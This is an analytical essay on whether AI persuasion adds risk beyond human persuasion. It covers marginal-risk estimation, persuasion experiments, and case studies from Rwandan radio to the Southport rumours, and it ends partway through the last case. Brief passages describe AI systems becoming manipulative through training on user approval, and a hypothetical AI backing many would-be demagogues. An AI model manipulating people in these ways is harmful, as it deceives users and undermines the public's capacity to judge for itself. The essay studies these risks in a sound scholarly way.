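# Whether AI persuasion adds risk to what human persuasion already does

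## What the question asks and how added risk is measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence systems to change what people believe, want or do. It includes chatbots that argue with voters about immigration, companion apps whose users come to them for advice, and programs that write propaganda for someone else to post. Hundreds of millions of people deal with AI-generated content every day, and much of its influence is harmless or useful, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies. The worry is that someone will use such systems to mislead a large part of a population, or that the systems will do so without anyone intending it, and that people will be harmed.

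Long before AI, preachers, newspapers, radio stations and rumours led many people to believe false things, and some of those people killed others or ruined themselves. Writers on AI draw opposite conclusions from this history.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on an internet forum, recounts a debate with a friend who thought that societies adapt to new tricks and push back. The essayist replied by citing Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte: "if he could do it so can an ASI!" (An ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is a hypothetical system far more capable than any person.) The economist Tyler Cowen, by contrast, predicted in a column carried by the Taipei Times (2023) that AI-generated misinformation would not be a major problem in the 2024 US presidential campaign, because other kinds were already so common. He thought that demand limits misinformation and that supply has never been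 short. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, endorsed the column and spelled out its premise that a falsehood needs little polish to deceive people already disposed to believe it.

### Two claims

The disagreement is partly about facts, but much of it comes from treating two claims as one. The *sufficiency claim* is that persuasion of ordinary human strength is enough to cause mass harm. The *addition claim* is that AI persuasion causes harm that human persuasion would not have caused anyway. History provides direct evidence about the sufficiency claim. If a man with a radio station could cause mass harm, an AI system would not need *superhuman persuasion*, meaning the ability to persuade better than the best human persuaders on the same task. Testing the addition claim requires comparing a world with AI to a world without it, and a list of past disasters doesn't provide that comparison.

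Evidence that human persuasion is enough to cause a massacre can count against the claim that AI adds risk. If ordinary rhetoric is enough and plenty of people are willing to use it, then something other than a lack of persuasive skill must be preventing massacres where none occur, such as the absence of a crisis, a working police force, or an unreceptive audience. More persuasion would then change little. As an invented example, suppose human agitators in some crisis would bring about a massacre with 90% probability. AI could add at most 10 percentage points, although it might still make the massacre larger. In a calm country where the probability is 5%, AI could raise it by much more, but the historical record gives much less reason to think that ordinary persuasion would cause a massacre there.

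Evidence that human persuasion is sufficient does not refute the claim that AI adds risk, because the famous cases are the successes. *levels of superpersuasion*, a forum essay that ranks degrees of persuasive power, accepts that AI could reach the human level, since humans do. It then argues that notorious leaders owed much of their success to their situation and to distribution, down to "a poster on every street corner". If so, many similarly gifted people must have failed because they lacked an opportunity, and a technology that made attempts easier might find more opportunities. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues roughly this when it imagines an AI backing many ambitious humans and dropping the ones who get nowhere. The argument depends on the number of attempts and hardly at all on their quality. It also assumes that there are currently too few would-be demagogues, which the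 essay does not try to establish.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) makes a more everyday case that AI adds risk. Long-running conversations allow persuasion in steps too small to notice, and nobody reviews the vast number of exchanges between users and machines. These are reasons to expect AI persuasion to differ from human persuasion, but the paper doesn't measure the size of the difference. Simon and Altay, in *Generative AI and elections*, think fears about elections are overblown on the available evidence and that readers should worry more about humans.

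### The terms, and the baseline

*Persuasion* is changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication, whether with good reasons or bad ones. It does not require intent. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) gives the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Google did not want the model to convince him of this.

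*Manipulation* is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Bengio and colleagues contrast it with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments that people can endorse as their own reasons, but they acknowledge that researchers disagree about how to separate the two. Some evaluations do not try to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) treats persuasion and manipulation as a single category and measures success in both by a significant shift of opinion. This makes measurement easier, but it means that a sound argument that changes someone's mind is counted as a risk.

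*Mass belief change* is a shift in what a large part of a population believes, within months or years. The *baseline* is the belief change and harm that would occur without AI. *Added risk* is expected harm with AI minus expected harm in the baseline. Expected harm is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. Added risk can be negative. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues list, conversations with an AI system lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, and enough such conversations could leave a population better informed than it would be without AI.

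Much of the literature calls added risk "marginal risk". *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for estimating it. The paper is about the misuse of models that anyone can download, but the same steps can be applied to AI persuasion. An analyst names the threat and who would carry it out, describes the existing risk and defences, and only then looks for evidence that the new technology adds risk. The analyst then assesses how easily new defences could be built and states the assumptions.

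In one worked case, Kapoor and colleagues judged that AI added little risk to the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for the job and defenders could use the new ones too. In another, they judged the added risk considerable for sexual images of real people altered without consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but the new models let people with no skill produce pictures of a chosen person. The fact that a harm predates AI therefore does not show how much AI adds to it. Kapoor and colleagues also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, including the one on disinformation. Evaluations seem not to have improved much since. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that a model which merely replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk, and that most evaluations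 still do not measure systematically against such a baseline.

Baselines for persuasion are hard to estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends starting from base rates (how often an event has happened in the past), together with historical cases and expert review. That works tolerably for common events such as fraud, but mass violence is rare and each episode has several causes, so a base rate for massacres due to persuasion would be very uncertain. The baseline also changes as people learn to distrust new media and defenders adapt. Because chatbots are now in daily use, researchers can no longer observe a present-day society without them.

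### How a chatbot argues

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of human writing, then on people's ratings of its answers. Before each reply, the program processes the conversation so far and any written instructions from the operator, so it can respond to an objection a person has just typed. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic, to argue that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. The instructions also told it to write at an eighth-grade reading level, acknowledge emotions and anticipate counter-arguments. One participant objected that such students had not gone through the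 legal process. The chatbot called respect for proper channels admirable, said that many of the students have no legal path open to them, and offered to explain why. The participant accepted the offer. A chatbot can also persuade without such instructions. Bengio and colleagues warn that training on user ratings may itself reward manipulation, and they cite studies in which training a model on whether users came away convinced made it more persuasive.

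### From a message to an act

A persuasive conversation harms nobody until someone acts on it, and a good deal has to happen in between. Chen and colleagues start from a distinction that the political scientist John Zaller drew between receiving a message and accepting it, and they object that almost all research on AI persuasion measures acceptance alone. Extending their two steps as far as action gives a rough accounting:

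**People moved to act = audience × share exposed × shift per contact × share of the shift that lasts × share who act on it − effect of opposing messages**

*Exposure* means that a person receives a message and reads, hears or answers it. The "shift per contact" here is the share of exposed people whom the message persuades. The table shows the calculation four times, using invented round numbers.

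| | Wide exposure | Wide exposure, shift doubled | Almost no exposure | Almost no exposure, shift doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Exposed (10% or 0.01%) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Won over (10% or 20%) | 100,000 | 200,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Still won over later (40%) | 40,000 | 80,000 | 40 | 80 |
| Ready to act (1%) | 400 | 800 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
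| After opposing messages win back a quarter | 300 | 600 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Doubling persuasive strength doubles the result in both settings, which adds 300 people when exposure is wide but only a third of a person when there is almost none. Any other pair of factors interacts in the same way. A highly persuasive message that everybody hears produces little if its effect fades within a day or if nobody has the means to act on it.

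To measure added risk, an analyst makes this estimate twice, once for the world with AI and once for the world without it, and takes the difference. If human campaigners would have moved 250 people in the wide-exposure case anyway, AI accounts for 50 of the 300. The analyst must then multiply that difference by the harm each person does, which can range from a wasted vote to a murder.

Some of these factors are low in practice. Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot about politics. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) made at least two statements to the chatbot. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown* likewise attributes the limited effects of targeted misinformation on most recipients to inattention. On durability, Chen and colleagues found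 in a survey experiment that a shift of about 13 points had shrunk to about 5, a little under two-fifths of its original size, about five weeks later. They did not measure action, and Burtell and Woodside, drawing on older psychological work, caution that a person can appear persuaded without any lasting change in behaviour.

The formula leaves out people's influence on one another, which is a serious omission. It treats the audience as separate individuals, each of whom a message either reaches or misses. In practice, the 300 talk to their neighbours, who may join them or talk them out of it. Burtell and Woodside note that people tend to conform to the views around them, so a false impression of popularity can change minds by itself. Whether the 300 become a crowd depends partly on *participation thresholds*, the number of others who must already be acting before a given person joins in.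 The product is therefore a poor first estimate for a riot, but a reasonable one for something like a vote, where each person's act counts separately.

Its factors also depend on one another. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found the paid survey-takers more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people who arrived through the Meta advertisements. Multiplying the shift measured in one group by another group's exposure can therefore overstate the result.

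### Reading a persuasion experiment

Most figures for the "shift" come from experiments designed like Chen and colleagues' first study. They recruited 5,198 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and randomly assigned them to four conditions. One group watched a video on an unrelated subject, and another watched a teacher argue for three minutes in favour of the tuition policy. The other two groups argued with a chatbot, which claimed to be human in one condition and identified itself as an AI in the other. Everyone then rated their agreement with the policy.

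The people who watched the unrelated video are the *control group*. Opinions change with the news, and a survey can itself prompt people to think about the issue. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so these influences affect all of them equally, and any difference between them larger than chance would produce is the effect of the message.

Researchers usually express that gap as a *percentage-point shift*, the average movement on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement, compared with a control group. If the control group averages 40 and the chatbot group 50, the shift is ten points. That could mean that everyone agreed slightly more or that one person in ten went from complete disagreement to complete agreement, and those two outcomes would count very differently in the accounting above. Some studies instead report the change in the share of people who support a policy, also in percentage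 points. Chen and colleagues give both kinds of figure. Support for the tuition policy rose by about 13 points, while the average over three related questions rose by 0.363 on a five-point scale, or about 9 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The two figures need not match, because the questions differ, but a reader who saw only one could get a rather different impression of the effect.

A success rate measures how often opinions moved, so it can't be used as a measure of how far they moved on average. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that six recent models achieved "successful persuasion" in 82% to 99% of cases. Its definition includes shifts in the opinions of other AI models as well as people.

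Testing the addition claim requires a human comparison, because a control group that hears no argument can show only that an AI system moved people. Four of the seven representative experiments in Bengio and colleagues' table had no human baseline. These include the largest of the seven, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Its 76,977 participants make the estimate precise, but the experiment does not measure what a human would have achieved. Other experiments do include people, and in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark (2026) summarises a set in which AI systems out-persuaded human experts. The choice of human comparison also matters. Chen and colleagues found their chatbot and the teacher's video about equally effective, but a video cannot respond to the viewer as a canvasser can.

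Both of Chen and colleagues' experiments were *preregistered*, meaning the researchers filed a public plan before they had results. This guards against measuring ten outcomes and reporting only the one that came out well, but it doesn't ensure that a study measures the right outcome. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI's risk assessment of its o1 model for relying mainly on how persuasive raters thought a message was, when earlier research had found that such impressions rarely match actual changes of mind.

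Even a careful experiment pays people to give their attention to a message they would otherwise skip. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners what share of a video's effect in the survey would remain if the video ran as an unskippable YouTube ad. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

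## How broadcast propaganda has changed beliefs and fed violence

The experiments described so far measure opinions. Historical research can measure broadcasting's effects on acts such as killings, denunciations and votes. In place of a control group, economists compare places that could receive a broadcast with similar places that could not.

A message from one source to many people can lead to violence in three ways. It can change beliefs, for instance by convincing listeners that their neighbours are plotting to kill them. The other two ways don't require anyone to think differently about the victims. The message can signal that the authorities permit violence, so that a man who already wants his neighbour's cattle learns that the police will leave him alone. It can also tell people where and when to gather, or whom to attack.

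The third route works partly because a broadcast is public. Suppose a man will join an attack once twenty others have. If he hears a call to arms on a station that the whole village follows, he can guess that the others heard it too, and he may set out expecting others to join him. He could not infer anything about his neighbours from the same words in a private letter. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014), a study of radio in the Rwandan genocide, includes a model in which each participant makes joining safer or more attractive for the next. Under that assumption, doubling the reach of propaganda can more than double the violence. The paper notes that participation can also have the opposite effect, since people may stay at home when others are already doing the killing. Crowds can also gather because of a rumour, without any broadcast.

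### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

Between April and July 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least 500,000 of Rwanda's Tutsis, who made up about a tenth of the population. They also killed many members of the Hutu majority who opposed the killing. A Tutsi-led rebel army had invaded from Uganda in 1990. A peace agreement signed in August 1993 was faltering when attackers shot down the plane of the Hutu president, Juvénal Habyarimana, on 6 April 1994. Hutu extremists took over the government within days.

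Their allies had already launched a radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), in July 1993, and it quickly became the most popular in the country. Its announcers reported rebel atrocities, accused Tutsis of conspiring with the rebels and called them cockroaches. After the coup, they also made it clear that the new government would not punish anyone for killing Tutsis or taking their property, and that Hutus who refused to take part would count as accomplices of the enemy. RTLM thus used at least the first two routes everywhere it could be heard. Its claims about who would be punished were also largely accurate, since militias and soldiers killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the new policy.

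RTLM's founders probably put their transmitters where they expected sympathetic listeners, so simply comparing places near a transmitter with places far away would mix up the effect of the radio with the effect of local politics. Yanagizawa-Drott avoided this problem by using Rwanda's hills. A ridge can block an FM signal from reaching one village while the next village receives it clearly. He entered the transmitters' locations and a digital map of the terrain into software that radio engineers use to predict reception, and calculated what share of each village's area could pick up the station. He then compared villages within the same commune (a local district; his sample had 128), adjusting for their distance from the transmitter, their altitude and how hilly they were. The remaining differences in reception depend mostly on whether a hilltop happens to be in the way. As one would hope,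 villages with better reception after these adjustments did not differ significantly in population or in their distance from towns and roads.

He measured participation by counting prosecutions in the *gacaca* courts, local tribunals that Rwanda set up in 2001 to try genocide crimes. About 77,000 people were charged with organised violence, mostly as members of local militias, and about 433,000 with violence as individuals. His data covered only 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages because the records named villages inconsistently.

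Full radio coverage raised the number of people prosecuted in a village by roughly 62% to 69% compared with no coverage. But few villages had close to full coverage. In the average village, reception was good enough in less than a fifth of the area, so the national effect is much smaller. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that RTLM caused about 51,000 people to take part, or 9.9% of all participants. The station accounts for 6.5% of the individual violence and 29% of the militia violence.

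The difference between those last two figures comes from spillovers between villages. Militia violence in a village rose when more of the people living within 10 kilometres could receive RTLM, whether or not the village itself could. Of the roughly 22,000 militia members whose participation he attributes to the station, about 6,000 are due to reception in their own village and about 16,000 to reception nearby. Nearby reception accounts for more of them because about 97,000 people lived within 10 kilometres of the average village, against fewer than 5,000 in the village itself. Per person exposed, its effect was only about a fifth as strong. He found no spillovers beyond 10 kilometres, and none for individual violence.

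Perpetrators' accounts suggest how this happened. In interviews by the journalist Jean Hatzfeld, which Yanagizawa-Drott cites, killers describe militia reinforcements who arrived by vehicle from surrounding areas to lead the larger operations. One man said the newcomers' enthusiasm was the hardest pressure the organisers put on him and the other killers. A young militiaman who had heard the radio could therefore draw in men who had not. Militia violence did not visibly increase at low levels of radio coverage but seems to have risen sharply at high levels. A model of participation thresholds would predict this pattern, though the margins of error are wide.

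These estimates rely on prosecutions, which are an imperfect record of who took part. If RTLM led to more deaths, it also left fewer witnesses to accuse anyone, which would make the estimate too low. Better access to radio might instead have helped survivors learn about the courts and bring cases, which would make it too high. RTLM had gone off the air by then, but places that could receive it might also have received other stations. Yanagizawa-Drott therefore ran the same analysis on Radio Rwanda, the state station, whose broadcasts during the genocide were much less extreme and which continued under the new government. He found no significant effect, which suggests that radio access alone does not explain the RTLM result, although for total violence the margin of error extends almost to the size of the RTLM effect. A separate household survey from 1999 and 2000, which does not depend on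 the courts, also showed more deaths among the children of women in villages with better RTLM reception. The increase was concentrated among sons, which is consistent with men and boys being the killers' main targets.

The spillover estimate is the least certain part. Neighbouring villages have similar reception, so errors in measuring a village's own reception could be mistaken for an effect of its neighbours' reception, or the reverse. Yanagizawa-Drott calculated that such errors would produce a spurious spillover about a thirteenth of the size he found, so they probably do not explain the result. But the true spillover could still be as little as a quarter of his central estimate. Since most of the militia effect comes from spillover, the 29% figure is much less precise than it looks.

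### Did the radio recruit the killers?

Many writers have claimed a far larger effect for RTLM than 10%. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations force in Rwanda, compared radio there to "the voice of God", and others nicknamed the station "radio machete". In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Scott Straus tested whether RTLM started the violence and whether it turned ordinary people into killers. He concluded that it was not the main cause of either.

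Straus's first objection is that the genocide was national, but RTLM's signal probably was not. Radio technicians disagree about how strong the signal was. Straus relies on testimony at the international tribunal for Rwanda that RTLM had a 100-watt transmitter in the capital, Kigali, and a weaker one on Mount Muhe in the west. Yanagizawa-Drott, using data from Rwanda's broadcasting agency, puts the Mount Muhe transmitter at 1,000 watts, ten times the strength of the one in Kigali. Estimates of radio ownership also vary. United Nations figures that Straus quotes put it below 10% of the population, but the 1991 census gives an average of 34% in the communes that Yanagizawa-Drott studied. People also listened together, so neither figure gives the size of the audience.

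The second objection concerns timing. Violence began within hours in some regions and took two weeks or more in others. Straus compared the starting dates in about two-thirds of Rwanda's communes with four different guesses at RTLM's broadcast area, and none fitted well. The most mountainous prefectures, where FM reception was probably worst, were among the earliest to see killing. He also counted calls to fight or kill, words such as "exterminate" and similar signs of incitement in 34 transcribed broadcasts, about 2,070 minutes of airtime. The most virulent broadcasts came from mid-May onwards, when most of the victims were already dead. However, only four of the transcripts date from the first month, so the evidence is thinnest for the most important period.

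The timing of the killings is strong evidence against the idea that RTLM set off the genocide. It is weaker evidence against Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate, which is about how many people in each village had taken part by the end, regardless of when the killing began. Straus also compared whole regions, while Yanagizawa-Drott compared neighbouring villages under the same local administration. Leading extremist politicians had their base in the mountainous north-west and could organise early attacks there with or without a radio signal.

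Straus's most direct evidence is his 2002 survey of a random sample of 210 perpetrators in 15 prisons, all of whom had been sentenced and had confessed. None named the radio as the most important reason they took part. When he asked directly whether the radio had led them to join the attacks, about 85% of the 176 who answered said no. Most said someone had recruited them in person. Local leaders and violent young men formed a core group, then went from house to house, or to markets, bars and public meetings, and collected others to hunt Tutsis or guard roadblocks. The respondents may have lied, but few blamed the radio even though it would have been a convenient excuse.

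Face-to-face recruitment is only a partial objection to the radio estimate, because broadcasts may have influenced the recruiters. If a broadcast convinced one militia leader, who then recruited thirty men who never heard it, all thirty would truthfully say that the radio had not incited them, although without the broadcast they might have stayed at home. This kind of indirect effect appears in the spillovers. Straus found that the minority who said the radio had incited them committed more violence and were more often leaders, but he doesn't know whether the radio was the cause, since the men most eager to kill may also have listened most keenly. He accepts that broadcasts encouraged some key individuals, helped local elites to coordinate, and showed everyone which faction had power. In and around Kigali, announcers named people and places that attackers then went after, but the tribunal's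 judgment lists only about ten such cases.

In his book chapter *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), published after Yanagizawa-Drott's study, Straus still rejects widespread, direct effects and accepts "marginal and conditional" ones. If "marginal" can include a tenth of the participants, he and Yanagizawa-Drott do not differ much on the overall size of the effect. They disagree more about what the radio contributed to the militias.

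A later article, *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, mainly objects that Yanagizawa-Drott measured where people could have heard RTLM, not who listened. FIRE, which publicised the article, is an American group that campaigns for free speech and so has a stake in the answer. Random differences between coverage and listening would normally make the estimated effect too small, but they also raise doubts about whether the effect is plausible. If a third of the people in a fully covered village listened, and they influenced nobody else, they would have had to take part at nearly three times the usual rate to raise participation in the whole village by 62%. Shared radios and recruitment within the village would lower that figure, but nobody can tell by how much without records of who listened to what.

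### German radio before and after 1933

Germany offers a rarer comparison because control of its radio network passed from the Nazis' opponents to the Nazis. In the last years of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars, the government decided what political news went on the air and largely kept the Nazis off it. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, pro-Nazi broadcasts filled the campaign for the 5 March election. In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) compared places with stronger and weaker radio reception through both periods.

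While the Weimar government was broadcasting its own political news, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in areas with access to radio. The 1933 campaign reversed that effect within about five weeks. The reversal is evidence that the content of the broadcasts mattered, because the listeners, receivers and transmitters were nearly all the same as before. If radio areas had resisted the Nazis only because they were more modern or more liberal, a change in who controlled the broadcasts should have made no difference.

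The Nazis became the largest party in parliament in July 1932, with 37% of the vote, even though the national broadcaster opposed them. They built this support through mass meetings, newspapers, posters and local organisation, in a country with about six million unemployed. Radio therefore did not create the movement, but it slowed its growth for a while and later helped it hold on to power.

Once Hitler was in office, radio propaganda helped the Nazi party enrol new members as the dictatorship consolidated. Later it led ordinary citizens to commit anti-Semitic acts and to denounce Jews to the authorities. Denunciation is telling because informers make an individual decision rather than following a crowd, and they have to expect that an official will act on their report. By then the second route, permission from the authorities, was fully available.

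Adena and colleagues found that Nazi radio was most effective in places where anti-Semitism had historically been high. That hostility was older than the broadcasts, so the radio cannot have produced it. In places where anti-Semitism had historically been low, the broadcasts made people less willing to act against Jews. It is less clear why the propaganda backfired there. Listeners who found the claims absurd may have come to distrust the people making them, or may have felt more need to show that they disagreed.

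Averages can hide this sort of division. Suppose two halves of a country's towns started out alike, and broadcasts then made denunciations 20% more common in one half and 20% less common in the other. The national average would show no change, even though Jews in the first half would be in greater danger.

### A film and a rise in lynching

In both of these countries, the government was behind the broadcasts when the worst violence took place. *The Birth of a Nation*, a silent American film from 1915, had no such backing. It was the first great commercial success of American cinema, and it portrayed Black men as brutes and the white supremacist Ku Klux Klan as the heroes who subdued them. Its distributors toured it around the country over about five years, so it reached different counties at different times.

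The economist Desmond Ang (2023), in *The Birth of a Nation: Media and Racial Hate*, used those arrival dates. He compared lynchings and race riots in a county before and after the film came, so he did not have to assume that counties on the tour were like the rest. Lynchings rose about fivefold in the month after it arrived. To study the longer-run effect, he needed something that influenced where the film was shown but was unrelated to how racist a county was, so he used the locations of theatres that existed before its release. By this measure, the film also increased local support for the Klan in the 1920s.

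The fivefold rise was from a very small number, because lynchings were rare in any single county in any single month. The dates of the tour were also not random, and a distributor might have booked the film into a town when racial tension was already high. Ang found that violence rose sharply when the film arrived, which makes this less of a worry than if violence had been climbing steadily beforehand.

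The film gathered large audiences in one building to watch the same glorified violence, which may have helped people who shared its views find one another, but it did not tell anyone to attack a particular person on a particular night. In much of the country, white viewers could already see from how seldom anyone stood trial for a lynching that they could kill Black people with little fear of prosecution. They did not need a government announcement to tell them so, whereas RTLM's announcers had to give their listeners that permission explicitly.

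### How much did the message do on its own?

In all three cases, many people were hostile to the victims before the propaganda reached them. The attackers had good reason to expect protection, either from a government or ruling party that wanted the violence or from local officials who let it happen. Opposing voices were weak, to varying degrees. In Germany the Nazis controlled radio after January 1933, and the effect of radio before then shows what an opposing broadcaster could do. Rwanda had at least 30 newspapers independent of the governing parties, but few people in the countryside could read them.

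Yanagizawa-Drott found that RTLM's effect was weaker where more Hutus had been to school, even though Rwandan history lessons had taught ethnic stereotypes that suited the regime. In communes where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary education was about six percentage points higher, full radio coverage had roughly half the effect. The pattern for literacy was similar. His explanation is that people who could read had access to less extreme news. He adjusted for a rough measure of wealth, though schooling may still stand in for other advantages. RTLM's effect on individual violence was stronger where Tutsis made up a smaller share of the population, perhaps because attacking them seemed less risky.

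The civil war, the president's assassination and the extremist government affected every village in Rwanda, with or without a radio signal, so comparing villages cannot measure the effects of those conditions. Yanagizawa-Drott's 10% is the effect of the broadcasts under those conditions. It does not show what the same broadcasts would have done in a peaceful country, and there is some reason to think they would have done much less. RTLM had been on the air for about nine months before April 1994. There was unrest during those months, but the genocide began only after the assassination and the coup. Straus names the civil war, a state able to mobilise people in every locality, and a long history of ethnic classification as the main causes. Even after the killing had begun, moderates in some areas held it off until hardliners pushed them aside, and Giti, a commune under government control,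 had no genocidal violence.

Some of what the broadcasts achieved also had little to do with persuasive skill. When RTLM's announcers said that killers would go unpunished, they were believable because they spoke for the people who would otherwise have punished the killers. A more eloquent station without that connection could have said the same things and been less convincing. The same would be true of a chatbot, however well it argued, unless its audience believed that it spoke for somebody with power. Skill probably mattered more in the first route, where the announcers had to make a Tutsi conspiracy seem real. But none of the three studies can separate the routes, because the same broadcasts and film screenings could have worked through any of them.

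These cases, like those of the famous demagogues, are also ones where the propaganda succeeded, and few researchers study hateful stations whose listeners did nothing. Research on ordinary election campaigns mostly finds weak effects, and Straus cites that research when he questions the larger claims about Rwanda. Yanagizawa-Drott also cautions that one historical case can support only limited conclusions.

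Even so, a 10% contribution to a genocide can mean an enormous number of deaths. If deaths rose in proportion to the number of participants, which Yanagizawa-Drott calls speculative, RTLM was responsible for about 50,000 of them. During the genocide, Dallaire asked foreign governments to jam the station. The US Department of Defense put the cost at about $4 million, and American officials decided against it, partly out of respect for Rwanda's sovereignty and for free speech. Jamming might have saved a great many people, but perhaps fewer than 50,000, because the estimate assumes that nothing else would have changed without RTLM. Yanagizawa-Drott acknowledges that other political figures might have taken its place.

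## How rumours and prophecies lead crowds to act on false beliefs

RTLM had transmitters and, from April 1994, a government behind it, but false beliefs have also led large numbers of people to act with much less organisation. In the 1850s, most of the Xhosa people of southern Africa destroyed their own food because of a teenage girl's prophecy. Villagers in India beat strangers to death in 2017 and 2018 after reading messages about kidnappers. In 2024, rioters in England attacked a mosque a day after people posted a false name for a murderer online.

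### The Xhosa cattle-killing of 1856–57

In April 1856 Nongqawuse, a girl of about 15, went out to the fields near the Gxarha River, in independent Xhosa country close to the British border. She came home saying that she had met messengers from the ancestors. She said they had told her that the dead would soon rise and bring new cattle and grain. But first the living had to throw away their stored corn, stop planting and kill all their cattle, which witchcraft had tainted. In many versions of the prophecy, the risen dead would also drive out the white settlers.

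Her uncle Mhlakaza, a diviner, took the message to the chiefs. Sarhili, the most senior of them, visited the river, was convinced and told his people to obey. The chiefs therefore gave the movement some direction, but Sarhili could not force distant households to slaughter their herds, and some chiefs opposed the killing. The historian Jeffrey Peires, who wrote the best-known account, estimates that about 85% of Xhosa men took part. The rest refused, and the disagreement split families.

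The Xhosa called the believers "soft", meaning that they gave way to the common will, and the refusers "hard". According to the prophecy, the dead would rise only if everybody obeyed, so the believers had a strong reason to put pressure on the refusers. When a promised date passed in 1856 and nothing happened, the believers therefore blamed the neighbours who still had cattle, and the cattle-killing went on. They then waited for 18 February 1857, when the sun was supposed to turn red, but it rose as usual.

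By then the Xhosa had killed between 300,000 and 400,000 cattle. About 40,000 people starved to death. In British Kaffraria, the part of the Xhosa lands under colonial rule, the population fell from about 105,000 to fewer than 27,000 as people died or left to look for food and work. These figures are estimates from patchy colonial records.

Historians disagree about how far colonial pressure was responsible. The Xhosa had lost land in a series of wars with the colony, the latest ending in 1853, and the governor, Sir George Grey, was transferring the chiefs' authority to British magistrates. A lung disease brought by imported European cattle was also destroying the herds. A man who expected to lose his cattle anyway gave up less by killing them, and he could see that something was wrong with them. Peires gives the disease great weight, while other historians put more emphasis on the loss of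 land, or on conflicts among the Xhosa between chiefs and commoners and between men and women.

British officials claimed that the chiefs had planned the disaster to drive a hungry people to war, while many Xhosa came to believe that Grey had tricked Nongqawuse. Peires rejects both conspiracy theories. Grey did exploit the famine. He restricted charitable relief, sent starving people to work on colonial farms, imprisoned chiefs and gave much of the emptied land to settlers. But colonial rule could have made people desperate enough to believe the prophecy without any official having invented it.

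### Kidnapping rumours in India

In May 2017, people in the eastern Indian state of Jharkhand began forwarding warnings on WhatsApp, a private messaging service, that gangs were stealing children. Between 12 and 18 May, crowds killed at least nine people there in four incidents. One crowd attacked four Muslim cattle traders passing through the village of Shobhapur. Another dragged three people out of a house in the village of Nagadih and beat them to death.

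Similar rumours spread through much of the country over the following year, including some that the gangs were after children's organs. People added the names of nearby places to the messages and attached real videos with false descriptions. One widely shared clip showed a man on a motorcycle snatching a child from the street. It came from a Pakistani child-safety film, but somebody had cut off the ending, which explained the film's purpose. On 8 June 2018, about 250 people in Panijuri, in the north-eastern state of Assam, beat to death two visitors, Nilotpal Das and Abhijit Nath, whom they suspected of being kidnappers.

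At least 23 people died in such attacks, and police made at least 600 arrests. The Indian government did not count lynchings, so these totals may be too low. Almost none of the places involved had a recorded child abduction in the previous three months.

Relatives and neighbours spread the warnings without any station or party organising them. Most seem to have meant well. A parent had little to lose by passing a warning on, but doing so endangered the next stranger to arrive in the village. In the state of Tripura, a crowd killed a man whom the authorities had hired to tour villages with a loudspeaker and tell people that the rumours were false.

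In at least some cases, the people who started the attacks used the fear of kidnappers to act on old grudges. The Jharkhand killings are hard to classify because the attackers there may also have had other motives. Some accounts treat the killings as "cow vigilantism", meaning attacks on people suspected of harming cows, which many Hindus hold sacred. That could explain why attackers chose Muslim cattle traders, but the three men who died in Nagadih were Hindus and had nothing to do with the cattle trade.

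### The false name after the Southport murders

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old with a kitchen knife attacked a children's dance class in Southport, a seaside town in north-west England. Three girls died. Police arrested him but did not publish his name.

The UK Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee later compiled a timeline of what followed. Its first social media entry is at 13:49, two hours after the attack, by which time people on X (formerly Twitter) were claiming that the attacker was a Muslim immigrant. At 16:49 an X user gave his name as "Ali Al-Shakati" and described him as an asylum seeker who had come to Britain by boat the year before. All of this was false. Channel3Now, a website based in Pakistan that presented itself as an American television channel, published the name as news, and others repeated it from there.

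Police said that evening that the suspect had been born in Cardiff, Wales. At about 20:30, a woman in Northampton wrote on X that for all she cared people could set fire to the hotels where asylum seekers were living. A court later jailed her for 31 months. On 30 July police announced that the name in circulation was wrong. X had already been showing it to users under "Trending in the UK", and TikTok had been suggesting it as a search. TikTok told the committee that it removed the suggestion on the evening it appeared and the search results a day later.

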